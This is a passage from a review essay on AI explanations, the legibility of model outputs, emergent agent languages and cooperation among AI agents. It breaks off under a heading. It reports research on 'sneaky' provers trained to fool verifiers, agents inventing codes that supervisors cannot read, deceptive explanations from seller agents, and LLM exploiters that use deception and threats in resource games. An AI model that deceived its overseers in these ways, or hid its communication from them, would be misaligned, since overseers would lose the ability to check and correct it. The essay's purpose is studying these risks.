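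Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent over-reliance by showing people the case for both answers whenever the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less readily in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. They still had to find the right answer themselves, and they got no warning when the AI was confident but wrong.

These results are typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' $g$), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

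Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) and argue that most gave people no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included versions in which people learned the correct answer after each decision. The table compares people who had AI help with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so a negative value means that one of them would have done better without the other.

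| Results included | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person more accurate than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI more accurate than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The last two rows come from Berger and colleagues, and the others from Vaccaro and colleagues. Feedback made little difference in studies without explanations, so Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how much to rely on the AI.

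This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, the interval includes zero, and no study varied feedback within a single experiment. A positive value also doesn't show that the explanations contributed anything. Bansal and colleagues gave people feedback after every decision, and those who saw explanations did better than either they or the AI did alone. That result would count in favour of explanations with feedback, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's confidence.

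### When can people use an explanation?

An explanation can improve a decision only if it helps the reader tell right advice from wrong. That is easiest when checking the explanation takes less work than solving the problem. If the purchasing agent writes that the cheapest chairs won't arrive until March, the manager can check the date on the supplier's page, but if the agent writes that the supplier "seems less dependable", she has to investigate the supplier herself.

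Few people used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, even when they could. When Bansal and colleagues analysed participants' own accounts of how they had used the AI, only 17 people, about 5% of those shown explanations, mentioned doing so. More said they used the highlights to read faster. A reader who stopped at the highlighted opening of one beer review would have missed its negative ending. Bansal and colleagues didn't vary the time available, but time pressure would probably encourage this kind of skimming and so increase over-reliance.

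Expertise should help too, since someone who knows the subject is more likely to notice a bad reason. The table fits this idea, because combining people with AI worked best when the people were better at the task. In one example from Vaccaro and colleagues, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. For detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. But this pattern concerns AI advice in general, and it poses a problem for explanations, because the people who most need one are often the least able to judge it.

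All of this assumes that the explainer's goal is to help the reader decide well. If the purchasing agent works as the clinic intends, it gains nothing when the manager accepts a bad recommendation. Both benefit from an explanation that exposes the agent's mistakes, and because their interests match, explanations can help them reach agreement. A seller's agent gains whenever she accepts, so its interests can conflict with hers, and it will do best with whatever explanation persuades her, even a deceptive one.

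How much an explanation should change the manager's mind depends on how often she would see it with a bad offer. Suppose four offers in five are good. If a convincing explanation comes with 90% of good offers and 30% of bad ones, seeing one raises the odds that the offer is good from 4 to 1 to

$$4 \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 12 \text{ to } 1.$$

If the seller's agent can write an equally convincing explanation for any offer, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the buyer should ignore the explanation. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that people find this difficult. A seller can make matters worse by choosing which offers to explain, because the persuasive explanations will then mostly accompany bad offers.

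Slack and colleagues had already shown that a company can hide a discriminatory classifier from explanation methods. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, selfish agents posed the same danger in conversation. They agreed to cooperate about as often as people did with each other, then frequently defected. A false promise differs from a false explanation, but both use fluent language to make a partner expect something untrue.

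Krajna and colleagues stress the gap between the producer of an explanation and its recipient. To make explanations more honest, they propose that explanations cover possible future outcomes and account for attitudes to risk and the decision-maker's computational limits. This would help the purchasing agent give the manager a fuller account, but it wouldn't restrain a seller's agent that profits from misleading her unless someone else could check what it said.

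Even an opponent's explanation can be useful if it can be checked. If the seller's agent justifies a higher price with a ten-year warranty, the manager can have the warranty written into the contract, but she can't do the same with a claim that another buyer has offered more. The agent can also mislead her with a genuine warranty by not mentioning that it excludes the wheels.

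## Does training systems to cooperate make them easier to understand?

Training for cooperation could make a system easier to understand, at least for its partners. A seller's agent may gain by confusing the clinic's manager, but an agent that needs its partner to understand it has a reason to be clear. If the purchasing agent earned its reward only when warehouse staff delivered the right chairs, vague orders would reduce its reward. The manager, who only reads the messages afterwards, might not find them any easier to understand.

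### Motion that reveals its goal

Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing two cups from a table, and the person will take whichever cup the arm leaves. The shortest path to the right-hand cup starts much like the shortest path to the left-hand one, so the person has to wait. If the arm first swings out to the right, the person can tell much sooner which cup it's going for.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the motion. A motion is predictable if it's the one that someone who already knows the goal would expect. Their model assumes that people expect efficient movement. If all goals are equally likely at first, then after the arm has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, the observer's belief in a goal $G$ is

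$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto \exp\big(-[\,C(\text{path}) + C^*(Q \to G) - C^*(S \to G)\,]\big),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the path so far and $C^*$ the cost of the cheapest route. The bracket measures how much of a detour the arm has made if $G$ is its goal.

Suppose an observer is guessing which of two cups a robot arm is reaching for, and every 2 cm of difference between the detours doubles the odds in favor of the cup with the shorter one. The cups are 20 cm apart and 40 cm ahead. When the arm has moved 10 cm forward on the straight path to the right-hand cup, it has made no detour for that cup and a 1.6 cm detour for the left-hand one, so the observer is 63% sure the goal is the right-hand cup. If the arm has also swung out to 10 cm right of its starting point, the detours are 2.9 cm for the right-hand cup and 9.0 cm for the left-hand one, and the observer is 89% sure. The curved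 path makes the goal clearer, but it is longer and would surprise someone who already knew the goal. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggerating motion to make its goal clearer helps only up to a point, beyond which it confused people and made them less confident about the goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that predictable and legible motion improved performance and increased people's trust and comfort when they worked with a robot on a physical task.

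This is good evidence that clarity helps a human partner, but the robot's motion was clear because the researchers built the observer's inference into the planner's objective, not because the robot learned to cooperate. Dragan also extended the method to deception, so the ability to model an observer favours clarity only when the robot and the observer share a goal. Legible motion also shows only where the arm is going, and the workings of the network that controls it could still be impossible to trace.

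### Writing for a weaker checker

Training itself has made the output of language models clearer. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time to check these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less optimized ones.

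The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, in a game with a verifier. The verifier was a smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the prover to be either "helpful" and write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky" and write incorrect ones that do. The reward depended on how a solution's verifier score compared with the average for the same problem and role:

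| Solution | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, score 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Any solution with an average or lower score | −1 | −1 |

In each round, the researchers trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, then trained the prover against it. A trick that worked in one round appeared in the verifier's training data for the next, so the prover had to find another. This amounts to adversarial training with misleading arguments instead of altered pixels, and the verifiers did become harder to fool. After the first round, new sneaky provers trained for 8,000 steps without finding a way to exploit verifiers that had a hundredth of their compute.

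To see whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 people judge solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the ones the model wrote before the game, and the model now solved many more problems. Sneaky solutions seemed to get harder to judge, but that result comes from a ten-person pilot that the researchers think may be flawed.

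The model had also trained on human-written derivations before the game began, so the game may have preserved a readable style more than it created one.

### What clarity costs

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give final accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

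Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could turn the solution into a readable proof. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver for correctness alone, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover they trained in the ordinary game.

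The loss almost disappeared, but only in one experiment with small, older models. The ordinary game may also have looked worse than it should because, as Kim and Lee note, its prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step of a solution can make sense on its own while the text skips reasoning that only a strong model can fill in.

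The translator kept the solver's final answer 99.8% of the time, but it could justify that answer with steps the solver never used. Someone could still use the translation to check the answer, but it wouldn't show a developer how the solver found it. Kirchner and colleagues treat explaining a model's reasoning as a separate goal from legibility.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that some cost is unavoidable. They study language drift, in which a model's language moves away from ordinary human use, and define it as

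$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(z, y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z, y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $z$ its written reasoning, $y$ its answer to a prompt $x$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Any limit on drift provably lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

But the definition counts better answers as drift. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 0.37, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has a drift of at least 1.06, even if both write their reasoning exactly as people do. Sullivan and Koller reply that if right answers follow wrong reasoning, the reasoning has lost its usual meaning. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much drift a model needs to be accurate enough for practical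 use. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Kim and Lee's result.

### Codes that only the team can read

The maths experiments included a listener with limited abilities, but agents that only have to understand each other often develop codes that people can't read. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed this with two small networks that started with no language. One saw an object with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles, giving 64 possible combinations. The other had to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions. Both gained 1 point if the final guess was right and lost 10 if it was wrong.

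The agents always learned to solve the game for the objects they trained on. The researchers also tested the agents on objects left out of training, and compared the agents' codes while restricting the number of symbols and the answerer's memory.

| Symbols (asker, answerer) | Answerer has memory | Success, training objects | Success, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
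| 3, 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3, 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When the questioner and answerer had 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and named each object with its own pair of symbols. With fewer symbols, the meaning of the second answer depended on the first. Each symbol had a consistent meaning, such as "blue" in reply to a question about colour, only in the last version, where the answerer had no memory. It couldn't tell the first question from the second, so it had to use its symbols the same way both times.

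That code also worked best on new objects, which suggests that cooperation on unfamiliar tasks could favour more systematic codes. But the reward alone didn't produce a systematic code, since all three codes earned full reward in training.

Agents that start with a human language can lose it through further training. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) linked two trained translation models, so that the first translated a text into a middle language and the second translated the result into the target language. It then trained the first model on how well the second one's output matched the correct final translation. The middle text, which was the only part an observer would have read to follow the exchange, drifted far from the original human language.

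Drift isn't always visible. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) measured structural drift, the loss of grammar and fluency, by the probability a language model assigned to the messages. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes pragmatic drift, in which speaker and listener adapt to each other until they interpret a message differently from how a person would. For example, two delivery agents might come to use "tomorrow" to mean "when the van is full". A manager reading their messages would be more likely to notice broken grammar than a familiar word with a new meaning.

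### Language models under pressure to be brief

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents based on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 would abandon English. One agent could see and treat a fictional alien patient, while the other had the treatment instructions but couldn't see the patient. The instructions changed every round, so the agents couldn't rely on memorizing them. The researchers ran 120 games of 15 rounds, with messages limited to either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. In half of the games, the agents could also talk between patients about earlier rounds, with no limit on length.

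With a large budget, the agents kept writing in English. With a small budget and discussions, they often developed short codes, and the average perplexity of their messages rose to 1,700, compared with 320 for agents with a large budget and no discussions. Perplexity here measures how poorly GPT-2, an older language model, predicts the text. It doesn't directly measure whether people can understand the messages, since a telegram would also score high even though people can read it. Because the agents agreed on their codes in the discussions, a supervisor who read those discussions could learn what many of the codes mean.

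In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), agents told to develop their own communication protocols often produced protocols that models understood better than people did. Agents could use such protocols to hide information from the people who supervise them.

### Why shared success doesn't favour human language

Suppose the purchasing agent has to tell a warehouse agent which of four colours of chair to send, using four symbols. There are $4! = 24$ ways to match symbols to colours. If both agents use the same matching, the right chairs arrive every time, so all 24 codes earn the same reward. With a larger code, too, the chairs and the reward stay the same if the sender replaces every message $m$ with $\sigma(m)$ and the receiver reverses the replacement before acting.

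If the symbols are the words "red", "blue", "green" and "grey", only one of the 24 codes uses them as people do. The reward doesn't favour that code unless a person, or a model that stands in for one, also has to understand the message. Otherwise, the code the agents learn depends on where they started and on what else the training rewards, such as brevity.

Sullivan and Koller prove a similar result for a single model. If training rewards only the final answer, the model's written reasoning can drift without limit, but training on written examples keeps the drift below a fixed bound. Their experiments suggest that the drift occurs mainly on tasks the model couldn't already do.

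### Clear to whom?

These results suggest that cooperation makes a system clear to the parties it has to coordinate with, but not necessarily to observers. The robot arm fits this pattern because its partner was the person watching, and so do Kottur and colleagues' networks, which had to coordinate only with each other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite a contrasting study by Vaduguru and colleagues (2026), who trained language models to communicate efficiently with people. The resulting conventions remained understandable to them.

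Although the people who judged the solutions in the maths game took no part in training, the small verifier acted as a stand-in for them. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to poor solutions. The researchers can't rule out badly chosen training settings as a cause, but the results suggest that observers benefit when the system's training partner has limits similar to their own.

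Training agents on many tasks at once can help keep their language readable, as a human listener can. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) found that this training made agents less likely to change the meanings of words. This is probably because a new meaning that suits one task can cause mistakes in another. The training helps preserve human meanings that agents already have, but it gives agents without a language no reason to invent human words.

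Observers can also learn a code that other agents have invented. In the alien-patient game, weaker models that had failed to invent a code could learn an existing one by watching messages and actions, without seeing any definitions. Someone monitoring the clinic's agents might do the same, but would need to see what the agents did as well as what they wrote. The monitor might also have to relearn the code after each retraining, since Sullivan and Koller found that separate training runs on the same data drifted in different ways.

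The clinic could instead have a small model read the agents' messages and try to reconstruct each order. Like the manager, this model would know nothing about the agents' earlier dealings. The agents would earn a reward only if the model succeeded, so they would have a reason to state clearly what they were ordering, but no reason to explain why they had chosen that supplier.

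## Does cooperation survive errors, strangers and exploiters?

A purchasing agent that states its orders clearly can still receive the wrong chairs because the seller made a mistake or cheated. The clinic could make its agent robust against cheating, but an agent that guards against it too strictly will stop cooperating with anyone.

Suppose the agent prepares for the worst partner in the prisoner's dilemma, as adversarial training prepares a classifier for the worst input within a fixed radius. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating could yield 0, while defecting yields at least 1, so the agent defects. Choosing at random doesn't help, because an agent that cooperates with probability $p$ gets $1-p$ on average against a constant defector, which is highest when $p = 0$. If the seller's agent takes the same precaution, both agents defect.

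An agent loses more by taking this precaution when it trades repeatedly with the same partner. Suppose each order has an 80% chance of leading to another, so the two agents trade five times on average. Tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The table shows the agent's expected total.

| Agent's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
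|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | 4 |
| Always defect | 9 | 5 |

Preparing for the worst still means always defecting, because that guarantees 5, while tit-for-tat guarantees only 4. But always defecting earns 6 less than tit-for-tat with a reciprocating partner and only 1 more with a defector. If these are the only two kinds of partner, tit-for-tat earns more on average whenever more than one in seven reciprocates. The conflict between robustness and cooperation therefore depends on which partners the agent prepares for, much as a classifier's robustness depends on the radius.

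### Mistakes between cooperators

Even honest partners make mistakes. A courier may damage a chair, or the agent may misread a delivery note and conclude that the seller has cheated. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that a partner's errors inevitably turn an agent into a constant defector if its strategy is to cooperate until the partner's first defection and then defect forever.

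Tit-for-tat also copes badly. Suppose both agents are cooperating and the buyer defects by mistake. In the next round the seller copies that defection, while the buyer copies the seller's earlier cooperation. They go on taking turns to defect until another mistake happens, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to leave both defecting. In a long game all four combinations of moves become equally common, so each agent averages

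$$\frac{3+0+5+1}{4} = 2.25.$$

Two agents that chose their moves by tossing coins would average the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the average approaches this value for any error rate between zero and one half, so making errors rarer only delays the decline. The delay can still matter, because two agents that each err once in a hundred moves have about a two-in-three chance of completing twenty orders without a mistake.

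The usual remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation but also forgives some defections. Forgiving too many would invite abuse, and Molander calculated the limit in 1985. Call the payoffs $T = 5$ for defecting against a cooperator, $R = 3$ for mutual cooperation, $P = 1$ for mutual defection and $S = 0$ for cooperating against a defector. If the agent forgives each defection with probability $q$, it has to deter two kinds of partner:

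- A partner that defects once and then cooperates again gains $T - R = 2$ immediately. In the next round it loses $R - S = 3$ if the agent doesn't forgive it, an expected loss of $3(1-q)$. The loss covers the gain only if $q$ is at most 1/3.
- A partner that always defects averages $P + q(T-P) = 1 + 4q$. This is no better than the 3 it would get by cooperating if $q$ is at most 1/2.

The agent has to meet both limits, so it can forgive at most

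$$q = \min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The encyclopedia's text gives 25% for these payoffs, but its formula gives one third, as does the equivalent formula in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015).

Forgiving one defection in three recovers nearly all of the payoff lost to errors. Two agents that forgive this often, and each err once in a hundred moves, average about 2.97. But the limit of one third assumes a long relationship. If the chance of another order is 80%, the relationship may end before a defection is punished, and by the same calculation the agent can forgive only one defection in six.

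Win-stay, lose-shift forgives mistakes without relying on chance. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. If two players use it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. In simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1993, 90% of runs reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift dominated 91.7% of those. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* describes a more cautious rule that normally plays tit-for-tat but changes its behaviour after its own mistaken defection. Two players using this rule are cooperating again three rounds after the mistake, without exposing themselves to exploitation.

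However, buyers and sellers often take turns, which makes forgiveness harder to sustain. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* considers strategies that remember only the last round. When players move simultaneously, win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable if cooperation is valuable enough and errors are rare. When they alternate, every stable cooperative strategy has to randomize after mutual defection, and none is evolutionarily stable.

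### Partners from outside the training set

Agents that trained together can fail to cooperate with a stranger, even when both have the same goal. For example, each of the 24 codes for four colours of chair works only between agents that share it. If the clinic switches to a warehouse whose agent learned its code separately, the right colour arrives a quarter of the time on average, which is no better than guessing. Training never penalized the agents for relying on an arbitrary code, because their partner always shared it.

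In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called other-play to discourage such conventions. In one of their examples, two players choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately this way would match only one time in nine. Other-play randomly relabels the interchangeable levers during training, so an agent can't rely on a particular one and learns to choose the tenth.

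The method also improved scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards, both when separately trained agents played together and in preliminary tests with people. But the designers have to know which labels are interchangeable, which is easy for levers and playing cards but much harder for the habits of a new supplier.

A good average score can also hide failures with unusual partners. In 2021, Knott and colleagues wrote tests for agents that share a simulated kitchen with a person in the game Overcooked. The tests covered unusual partner behaviour and situations, and they revealed effects of different training methods that mostly did not show up in the average score.

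Cooperating with strangers who have their own interests is harder still, since a misunderstanding can look like a defection. Robert Axelrod tested cooperation between strangers in two computer tournaments in the early 1980s, which paired strategies from many designers. Tit-for-tat won both, and Axelrod attributed this partly to its clarity, which lets partners predict it. Later results are less favourable to clarity. In a tournament that closely replicated his, tit-for-tat came fourteenth of fifty, and the top two strategies were considerably more complicated.

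Researchers have since trained strategies, including small neural networks, against a library of about 230 others. The trained strategies do well in many different mixes of partners, but their moves are hard to predict. The encyclopedia suggests that their success may refute the advice to be clear. The partners in these mixes came from the library used in training, so the results don't show how the strategies would do against strangers. Still, the results are evidence that an agent can cope with varied partners without being easy to predict.

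### One exploiter in a group

In a group, an agent can't always withhold cooperation from a cheat without hurting everyone else. If one agent overfishes and another retaliates by doing the same, there are fewer fish for the whole group. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) simulates language models sharing a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. Two similar scenarios involve a pasture and a polluted river.

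With a full lake, the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Suppose three of four agents take 12 tons each and the fourth takes 25. They catch 61 tons, and the remaining 39 double to 78. The same catch the next month leaves 17, which double to 34, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. The other three could prevent this by cutting their combined catch to 25 tons, but then the greedy agent would keep half of the sustainable catch. If they retaliate by fishing more, the lake collapses sooner.

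GPT-4o was the most successful of the 15 models in the study, and its resource lasted the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs. To test whether this cooperation was robust, Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to establish habits. They then added a newcomer that hadn't seen the earlier months and had instructions to maximize its own profit without regard for the others. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, the average survival time from 9.3 to 6.6 months, and the average gain per agent from 66.0 to 34.8.

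Sometimes the group persuaded the newcomer to take less. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then a smaller one after the others talked to it. However, the comparison is small, with only fifteen runs behind each percentage, and survival fell from eight runs to five. The models are also old.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, used the same simulation with a more capable exploiter. They defined six kinds of uncooperative behaviour:

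- *Greedy exploitation* takes more than a fair share.
- *Strategic deception* makes cooperative promises and breaks them.
- *Threat* demands resources and warns of the consequences of refusal.
- *Punishment* imposes costs on rule-breakers or competitors, even at the agent's own expense.
- *First-mover advantage* takes resources early, so that the others have to accept what is left.
- *Panic buying* takes too much out of fear that others will do so first.

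Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for the uncooperative agent, discarded unsuitable ones, chose the best and revised it after each round. The other three agents had no special defence. The table compares results for fully cooperative groups and groups with one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six behaviours.

| Model | Lasted 12 rounds: cooperative | Lasted 12 rounds: one uncooperative | Average rounds: cooperative | Average rounds: one uncooperative |
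|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

According to the paper's summary, cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two GPT models. Mistral 7B exhausted the resource in the first round even without an exploiter. With the GPT models, one determined exploiter was usually enough to destroy cooperation. Greed and first-mover advantage caused the fastest collapse. Deception took longer, and punishment was the least destructive because it began only after another agent took too much.

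Punishment is also the closest of the six to conditional cooperation. In one sample plan, the agent takes no more than 8 units a round until somebody else exceeds that limit, then takes 40 in every later round. This is the unforgiving strategy from the two-player game, but at the lake a single violation makes the punisher ruin everyone. A conditional cooperator in a group needs a penalty that falls mainly on the offender, such as a fine or exclusion, and the simulation's rules provide neither.

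An exploiter can reduce cooperation even between agents it never meets. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* models agents that sometimes treat one partner according to how another treated them. If everyone else plays tit-for-tat, a single agent that always defects can eventually lead the whole population to defect. If the others forgive one defection in three, some cooperation survives, so forgiveness limits the damage from exploiters as well as from errors.

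### Rules that make cooperation safe

Instead of making each agent more resistant, the designers of a marketplace can change the rules. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways to do this:

- *Repetition* lets the same agents meet again and remember what happened.
- *Reputation* gives each agent a new partner every round and shows it the partner's past moves.
- *Mediation* lets agents hand their decision to a third party whose plan everyone knows.
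- *Contracts* let agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does.

A mediator can remove the conflict between cooperating and preparing for the worst. Suppose it cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, an agent that delegates gets 3 if its partner also delegates, and otherwise gets what it would have got by defecting. Its worst payoff is therefore 1, the same as if it always defected.

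A contract that makes each agent pay the other 3 for defecting can do even better. A lone defector then keeps only 2, and its partner receives 3. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. Cooperating earns 3 whatever the partner does, so even an agent that prepares for the worst will cooperate. This protection depends on enforcement of the payment, which was automatic in the experiment.

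Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among self-interested players, if repeated games are likely enough to continue and reputation covers earlier partners' records too. But unconditional defection by everyone also remains an equilibrium. To see what language models would do, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models had instructions to maximize their own points in four games:

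- the prisoner's dilemma
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the return
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players choose prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other

For mediation and contracts, the agents also wrote and voted on the proposals. Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected.

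Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection for self-interest. They began with equal shares of the six models, and the higher-scoring models became more common over 1,000 steps. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
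| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection removed what little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it increased cooperation, because models that handled the mechanism badly earned less and became rarer. This is good evidence that self-interest can support cooperation under suitable rules. But selection could choose only among six fixed models, all since succeeded by newer ones. It couldn't produce a model trained to find loopholes in a contract or to exploit a forgiving partner. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* treats performance against stronger and more strategic agents as an open question.

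Reputation is the mechanism closest to trading with strangers, and it worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80–100% of the time. A record of defections can be misleading, since an agent that defected to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself. Seeing the records of a partner's earlier partners should help the models tell punishers from cheats, but they cooperated slightly less with this information, though the difference is within the margin of error. Tewolde suggests that extra history may become clutter, in which case showing more of a partner's past won't necessarily make it easier to use.

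### Are cooperative agents easier to exploit?

An agent that cooperates unconditionally is easy to exploit. In the experiments without a mechanism, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and scored −0.13, less than it would have got if everyone had defected. The other five models scored between 0.09 and 0.14, partly by benefiting from its cooperation. GPT-4o may not have cooperated out of generosity, because it sometimes chose its move at random to stay unpredictable, even after recognising that defecting would score higher.

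Contracts didn't fully prevent exploitation. In the equal mix, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 with contracts, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if all the models had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. Claude's average varied widely between games, but it rose to 0.80 once selection had made the occasional defectors rarer.

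An exploiter may also be able to fake the signal an agent relies on. In a follow-up experiment that Tewolde describes, language models cooperated more when their partner was scored as similar to them. It made little difference whether the score came from meaningful tests or random controls. A seller that could influence such a score might therefore gain cooperation without being similar in any way that matters.

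Conditional cooperation limits these losses by responding to what a partner does. The table shows long-run averages per round against a partner that always defects, with no errors.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.5 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one in three | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |

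Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so both players get the same long-run average payoff. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that copying the partner's move from several rounds ago also gives both players equal average payoffs, whatever the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat gives up some of this protection to recover from mistakes, but a constant defector still averages less than the 3 points per round it could get by cooperating. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the defector averages exactly 3, so with these payoffs it gains nothing by switching to cooperation.

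This protection works only against partners that care about their own payoff and can't hide their past behaviour. A saboteur may accept 2.33 if its aim is to hurt the clinic. A seller that reopens under a new name after every order would face the clinic's first move every time and earn 5 instead of 3. The clinic would then need a reliable way to identify sellers, or an arrangement that doesn't depend on past behaviour, such as an enforceable contract or an agent that can read its partner's program before acting.

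Conditional cooperation also gives attackers a new target, the agent's record of who defected. A rival could forge a complaint about late deliveries, causing a purchasing agent to punish an honest supplier and the supplier to retaliate. Forgiveness reduces this harm but doesn't eliminate it. Two agents that forgive a third of defections get an average payoff of about 2.97 when errors affect one move in a hundred, but about 2.74 when false signals and other errors affect one in ten. Making the purchasing agent better at spotting forged complaints would therefore help it keep cooperating with honest suppliers.

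## Is a group of cooperating AI systems more robust than one?

The clinic could have five purchasing agents check whether a complaint is forged and go with the majority, instead of relying on one. Unlike the agents at the lake, agents that share a task in this way don't gain by defecting. But they can still make mistakes, and an attacker may control some of them. Whether the team is more robust than one agent depends largely on whether its members fail on the same complaints.

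### When voting helps

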